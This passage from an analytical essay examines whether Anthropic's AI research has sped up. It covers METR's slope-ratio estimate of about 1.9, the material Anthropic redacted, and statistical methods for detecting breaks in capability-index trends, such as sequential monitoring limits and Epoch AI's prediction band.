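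The next model, Opus 4.7, suggested a jump, because it scored only 1.0 point above the old trend, within the range of error. It didn't affect the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and so wasn't a company record. This is a disadvantage of using only record-setting models. Once a very strong model has set the record, the series excludes weaker models that fall back to the old trend.

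Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It attributed the gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research. *Overview*, a digest of the card, describes these factors as advances by human researchers.

### METR's estimate of 1.9

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on more models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw scores for unreleased models, and dated these models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them.

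METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

An interval that starts at 1.5 is good evidence against an unchanged trend, but it comes from only one way of analysing the data. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when the data was analysed in other ways. The table lists the variations with public figures, including two by dprkay, who redrew METR's chart.

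| Analysis | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, with unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's own estimate, before METR added newer internal models | about 1.7 |
| A jump at Mythos Preview, then a new slope | 1.63 |
| The same, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The evidence for a lasting change relies heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same growth rate before and after it. The unreleased models keep improving too quickly to fit that pattern.

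If growth stayed at 13.6 points a year and a permanent jump of 5.8 points came halfway through the year, a line fitted to that year would be 1.5 to 1.6 times as steep as before, which is near the bottom of METR's interval. A jump alone could therefore explain much of the measured speed-up, but probably not all of it. In dprkay's fits, the slope ratio is still above 1.6 after allowing for a jump.

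The internal models provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Two of them share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, an error that affects one version would probably affect the other.

dprkay finds that recent scores rose by 34.8 points a year for Anthropic's smaller models, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos line. The smaller models can't keep gaining on the larger ones indefinitely. They may be catching up because Anthropic can train them on the larger models' outputs. If so, their scores should rise more slowly once they have caught up.

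### Why the estimate falls to 1.4

Including models from every developer lowers the slope ratio from 1.9 to 1.4, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the change. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores are a poor guide to real capability and the comparison among Anthropic's own models is more trustworthy.

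A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. On the public index, OpenAI's models held the record in early 2026, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took it in June. A company that moves from behind to ahead has to improve faster than the record over that period, even if the record's pace doesn't change. Its speed-up is real, but some of it may come from adopting methods that others already use. Catch-up also made language models' training compute grow unusually fast until it reached the overall frontier.

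The two ratios are also suited to different questions. Anthropic's policy concerns its own rate of progress, so a comparison among its own models is appropriate there. The 1.4 is more relevant to whether AI as a whole has sped up since late 2025.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster.

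Outsiders can examine the AECI chart but can't check the rest of METR's case. The full case may be stronger than the public one, since METR based its conclusion on more evidence than it could print. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. The redacted material is therefore better treated as the informed judgement of a few people than as a second measurement that confirms the chart.

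METR disclosed other limits on its independence. It took no payment, but criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

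### "Not yet" a factor of two

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly boosted the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the leading indicators in the private report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

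METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

No measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The 95% interval for METR's later estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is more than forty times as wide as that difference. A policy with a threshold at exactly two therefore needs a rule for uncertain estimates, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome. By METR's estimate, Anthropic has crossed the threshold if a doubling only has to be plausible, but not if the central estimate has to reach two or the whole interval has to lie above two.

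The harm each kind of mistake would do is a better guide. If we treat METR's interval as a skewed bell curve with its median at 1.9, the probability that the true ratio exceeds two is about 40%. Declaring the threshold met is then the better choice if a missed warning would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm (0.6/0.4). An early warning is meant to give people time to prepare, so missing one probably does far more than 1.5 times as much harm. The 40% doesn't account for the disagreement between methods of analysis, so that figure is uncertain.

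The answer also depends on what the current pace is compared with. The slope ratio compares progress now with progress in the past, whereas the sentence in the August report compares progress with AI's help to progress without it. Suppose AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, which is METR's guess. Without AI, Anthropic would now be improving at 1.18 times its old pace (1 + 0.2 × 0.9), so AI makes its progress 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18). For AI to double the pace compared with progress without it, the slope ratio would have to be about 2.7. By the same rough calculation, the probability of a ratio that high is about 4%.

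The April system card supports the stricter meaning, because it says that the model's own contribution matters, not the overall pace of the laboratory using it. The July policy, as Cotra describes it, requires the overall pace to double and AI to be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold on that reading.

Anthropic has since declared that its progress has sped up. In early November, it wrote in the prospectus for its stock offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended this on 10 November to say it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that this model had probably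 not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the amendment concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go. But outsiders have no published forecast to check the determination against.

### What caused the speed-up?

A slope ratio can't show what caused an acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this one, but dprkay points out that a switch between model sizes could still have made scores jump. This could happen without any change in compute growth if Mythos Preview used as much compute as the long-run trend predicted and smaller models such as Opus 4.7 used less.

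METR's 80% figure for AI's share applies to the current acceleration, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. The timing fits this, since the faster trend starts in October 2025, before Opus 4.5 came out and months before staff could use Mythos Preview, so neither model can have started it. A single trend line from October 2025 onwards may therefore combine an early speed-up from other causes with a later one from AI. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

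Hiring is another possible explanation. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher also favored an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

Cotra offers a way to check whether AI could plausibly be responsible for a speedup. Capabilities improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute growth hasn't changed, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress, so for overall progress to double in speed, algorithmic progress must more than double in speed. Algorithms would have to improve three times as fast if they used to contribute half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to contribute two-thirds.

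Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so speeding up their work speeds up discoveries by a smaller amount. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making discoveries two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about tenfold, because the easiest improvements run out sooner when progress is faster.

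Anthropic staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure but supports it only weakly. METR warned in its review of the February report that people judge such effects poorly in surveys, and the calculation would have given a very different answer if labour and experiments didn't matter equally.

### A steady index at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no comparable change. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

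If using AI to write code were enough to double the pace of progress, Google's index should have started rising faster too. It didn't, which suggests that the effect depends on how good a company's internal models are, or on how much of the research itself those models can do. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, since one company can speed up while another doesn't.

Google's account may also have changed within weeks. In an interview published on 29 November, its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

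The companies' indices use different benchmarks, which could partly explain why one trend is steady and the other bends. Scoring each company's models on the other's benchmarks, and dating all the models from first internal use, would show how much of the difference remains.

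## How soon could a real change be detected?

METR measured Anthropic's speed-up in October 2026, about a year after it seems to have begun. Detecting such a change earlier would mean relying on only a few new scores. How soon a change can be detected depends on its size, the noise in the scores and how many false alarms people will tolerate.

### Checking at every release

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change. Lowering the threshold for an alarm increases power but also causes more false alarms. The break tests described earlier are run once on a finished data set, but someone watching for an acceleration tests again whenever a company releases a model. Each new test is another chance of a false alarm.

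Suppose an analyst averages the new scores' deviations from the old trend and declares a change if that average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If nothing has changed, a single look gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The table shows how this rate changes with more looks, assuming independent errors and equal amounts of new data between looks.

| Looks | Chance of at least one false alarm | Limit that keeps the total at 5% |
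|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 5 | 14% | 2.41 |
| 10 | 19% | 2.56 |
| 20 | 25% | 2.67 |

The limits in the last column work only if the analyst decides in advance when to stop looking. In *Monitoring Structural Change*, Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996) report that if monitoring goes on indefinitely, a test with any fixed limit has probability one of eventually signalling a break that never happened. This is because the total of n errors keeps straying as far as √(2 ln ln n) standard errors from zero, a distance that grows extremely slowly but has no upper bound.

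The solution is a limit that rises as data accumulate. If the first look comes after m observations, a limit of

√(7.78 + ln(n/m))

standard errors after n observations keeps the total chance of a false alarm at about 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The limit starts at 2.8, reaches 3.2 with ten times as much data and 3.5 with a hundred times as much. Chu and colleagues proposed two procedures with rising limits. One adds up forecast errors as they arrive, and the other compares updated estimates of the trend with the original ones. In their simulations, both kept false alarms under control, and larger changes affected how soon the alarm came. But the theory is for large samples, and the capability index gets only about seven new records a year.

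### An acceleration planted in synthetic data

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their capability index, the forerunner of the ECI, could reveal an acceleration. They created artificial data in which they knew the answer. With their example settings, the test works like this:

1. Generate 600 AI models spread over ten years. Their capability rises steadily until the start of 2027 and twice as fast afterwards, with random noise of 0.05 units.
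2. Generate 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rises at the old rate throughout.
3. Test each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and keep only scores between 5% and 95%.
4. Estimate the models' capabilities from those scores, and fit a two-piece line to the frontier models, with the date of the bend left open.
5. Count the acceleration as detected if the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeds a threshold.

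With moderate noise, and with every model speeding up, this procedure detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it eightfold, from half the baseline to four times the baseline, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

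The procedure detected accelerations quickly, but it also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would therefore multiply the odds of one by only 2.6 (1/0.38), which would raise a probability of 10% to about 23%.

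As with Anthropic's slope ratio, a ratio measured soon after a bend depends mostly on one model's score. At the simulated growth of about 0.55 units a year, a model released one month after the bend would double the slope by scoring only 0.046 units above the old trend. That difference is less than one standard deviation of the noise. Ho and colleagues call their procedure ad hoc, recommend it only for flagging cases that need more investigation, and suggest borrowing better methods from sequential testing.

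The procedure did worse on real scores. The slope ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2, so the procedure would not have raised an alarm even 19 months after the April 2024 bend.

The simulation was also easier than reality in some ways. It used normally distributed noise, but three of the four statistical tests on the real residuals rejected normality. The formula printed in the paper adds noise only to models released before the acceleration, although this may be a slip. The simulated acceleration was sudden, but Ho and colleagues caution that real ones may be gradual.

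### Epoch AI's prediction band

A prediction interval gives a more careful alarm, because it takes account of noise. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a 90% interval for the next record on the ECI, extending to January 2027. To build it, Epoch took 500 resampled versions of the index, in which the models' scores differ slightly, and fitted a straight line to the record-setting reasoning models in each. It then averaged the 500 forecasts:

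P(next record ≤ x) = (1/500) Σ F((x − a − bt)/s)

The intercept and slope of one of the 500 lines are a and b, s is the typical distance of the records from that line, and t is the date. F is Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails that account for the uncertainty in estimating s from only 13 or so records. The band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the combined distribution.

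On 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set the last record in Epoch's data, the trend was at 162.0, with a band from 158.9 to 166.9. By 26 November the trend reaches 168.6, with a band from 165.0 to 174.7.

The band is probably somewhat too wide. The 13 records lie only about 1.2 points from the trend line on average, and an ordinary regression that treats their scores as exact gives a range of 166.0 to 171.1 for late November. Much of the extra width comes from resampling, which adds new errors to scores that already contain some. But all 500 forecasts assume a straight line, so the band does not allow for a curved trend.

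Epoch designed the band for a single new record. If the trend holds, each record has a 5% chance of landing above the upper edge. With seven records a year and independent errors, the chance that at least one lands above it in a year is 30%. Errors in the fitted line affect all the records together, so the true chance is lower.

### How long a doubling would take to show

The trend rises by about 14 points a year. If the pace doubled on 9 June 2026, the expected score would rise by 28 points a year, while the upper edge of the band rises by about 17. The expected score would start 5 points below that edge and reach it around 12 November, five months later.

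Even then, a new record would have only a 50% chance of landing above the band. If records kept scattering by about 1.2 points, the chance would reach 80% in mid-December and 90% at the end of the month. Detection also depends on a new record appearing, and records have come an average of 53 days apart.

The next table shows how many months the expected score would take to reach the band's upper edge after other changes in pace, assuming that the band keeps widening at the same rate after January 2027.

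| New pace | Band half as wide | Epoch's band | Band twice as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old one | 13 | about 60 | never |
| 1.5 times | 5 | 13 | about 60 |
| 2 times | 2.3 | 5 | 13 |
| 3 times | 1.1 | 2.3 | 5 |

Halving the noise speeds up detection exactly as much as doubling the extra growth does. A 25% acceleration would go undetected for about five years, because the band widens almost as fast as the scores rise above the trend. The size of the change affects these delays much more than it affected those in Ho and colleagues' simulation.

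A gradual change takes longer to detect. If the pace rose evenly over a year until it had doubled, the expected score would reach the edge of the band after about 12 and a half months. In the first five months, the gradual change would add only about 1.2 points, compared with 6 for a sudden doubling.

Reducing false alarms also delays the detection of a real change. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over a year of records, the upper edge would have to be about one and a half times as far from the trend. The expected score would then take around nine months to reach that edge after a doubling.

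The index can also delay detection, because Epoch AI gives a model an index score only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10% and 90%. A model far ahead of its predecessors might exceed 90% on most existing tests, and Epoch AI then couldn't score it until it had results from harder ones.

### The scores since September

Several strong models have come out since Epoch built the band. The table compares them with it.

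| Model | Score | Trend | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 166, later 169 | about 166 | 162–172 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, scored by 23 October | 166 | about 167 | 163–173 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | 174 | 167.9 | 164.4–173.9 |

Only Fable 5.2 reached the edge, 173.9, but Bogaart and colleagues give its score as a whole number, so we can't tell which side it falls on. According to Hong, the other model at the top of the index is GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a week later, so Fable 5.2's score isn't peculiar to one company's models.

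If the pace had doubled in June, the expected score on 9 November would have been 173.8, almost exactly what Fable 5.2 scored. That score is about four times as probable under the doubling as under the old trend, but a one-time jump of 6 points would explain it equally well. If the pace did double in June, a record set in early March 2027 should score about 183. It should score about 179 if there was a one-time jump, and about 173 if the old trend still holds.

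Revisions to the index make the comparison less certain. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 when Lee analysed GPT-6 Astra, but 166 in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, before Epoch changed its method. GPT-6 Astra's original score of 166 lies on the old trend, while its revised score of 169 is close to what a June doubling predicts. At 14 points a year, a 3-point revision equals 11 weeks of progress. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar upward shift, it would have been well inside the band on the September scale.

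A fair check would rebuild the band with the current method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new version of the index, which gives a probability distribution for each model's capability. Epoch could draw 500 sets of capability scores from those distributions, use them in place of the 500 resampled versions, and repeat the rest of the calculation. It could also vary the value it substitutes for perfect scores, since Tim H found that this choice affects the results.

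### Why a slowdown is harder to see

In a series made up only of records, an acceleration is easy to notice because the new records are unusually high. Disappointing models released during a slowdown never enter the series, so at first the only sign of the slowdown is that no new record appears.

In summer 2026 the band could not have revealed a slowdown. Fable 5 held the record at 162.5, and the lower edge of the band stayed below that score until 17 September, so any new record before then would have landed above the edge, however slow progress had become. If the pace had halved in June, the expected score would not have fallen to the lower edge until mid-December. New records would also have come less often, leaving fewer chances to notice the change.

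If progress had stopped completely, an analyst would have had no new scores to compare with the band and could have judged only by the time since the last record. If records arrived at random, once every 53 days on average, a gap would have to last more than five months to be less than 5% likely. Past gaps have varied less than random arrivals would, so a somewhat shorter gap might be convincing. The longest gap since the first reasoning models was 104 days, between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Epoch collected its data on 1 September, the latest gap had lasted 84 days, which was no reason to infer a slowdown.

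Models that fall short of the record can fill in such gaps if the analyst compares them with similar earlier models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, scored 161.6, which was not a record and was 2.1 points below the trend. The four Opus models before it, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, had been 2.2 to 4.3 points below. Opus 5 had therefore kept pace with the trend, even though the record had not moved for six weeks.
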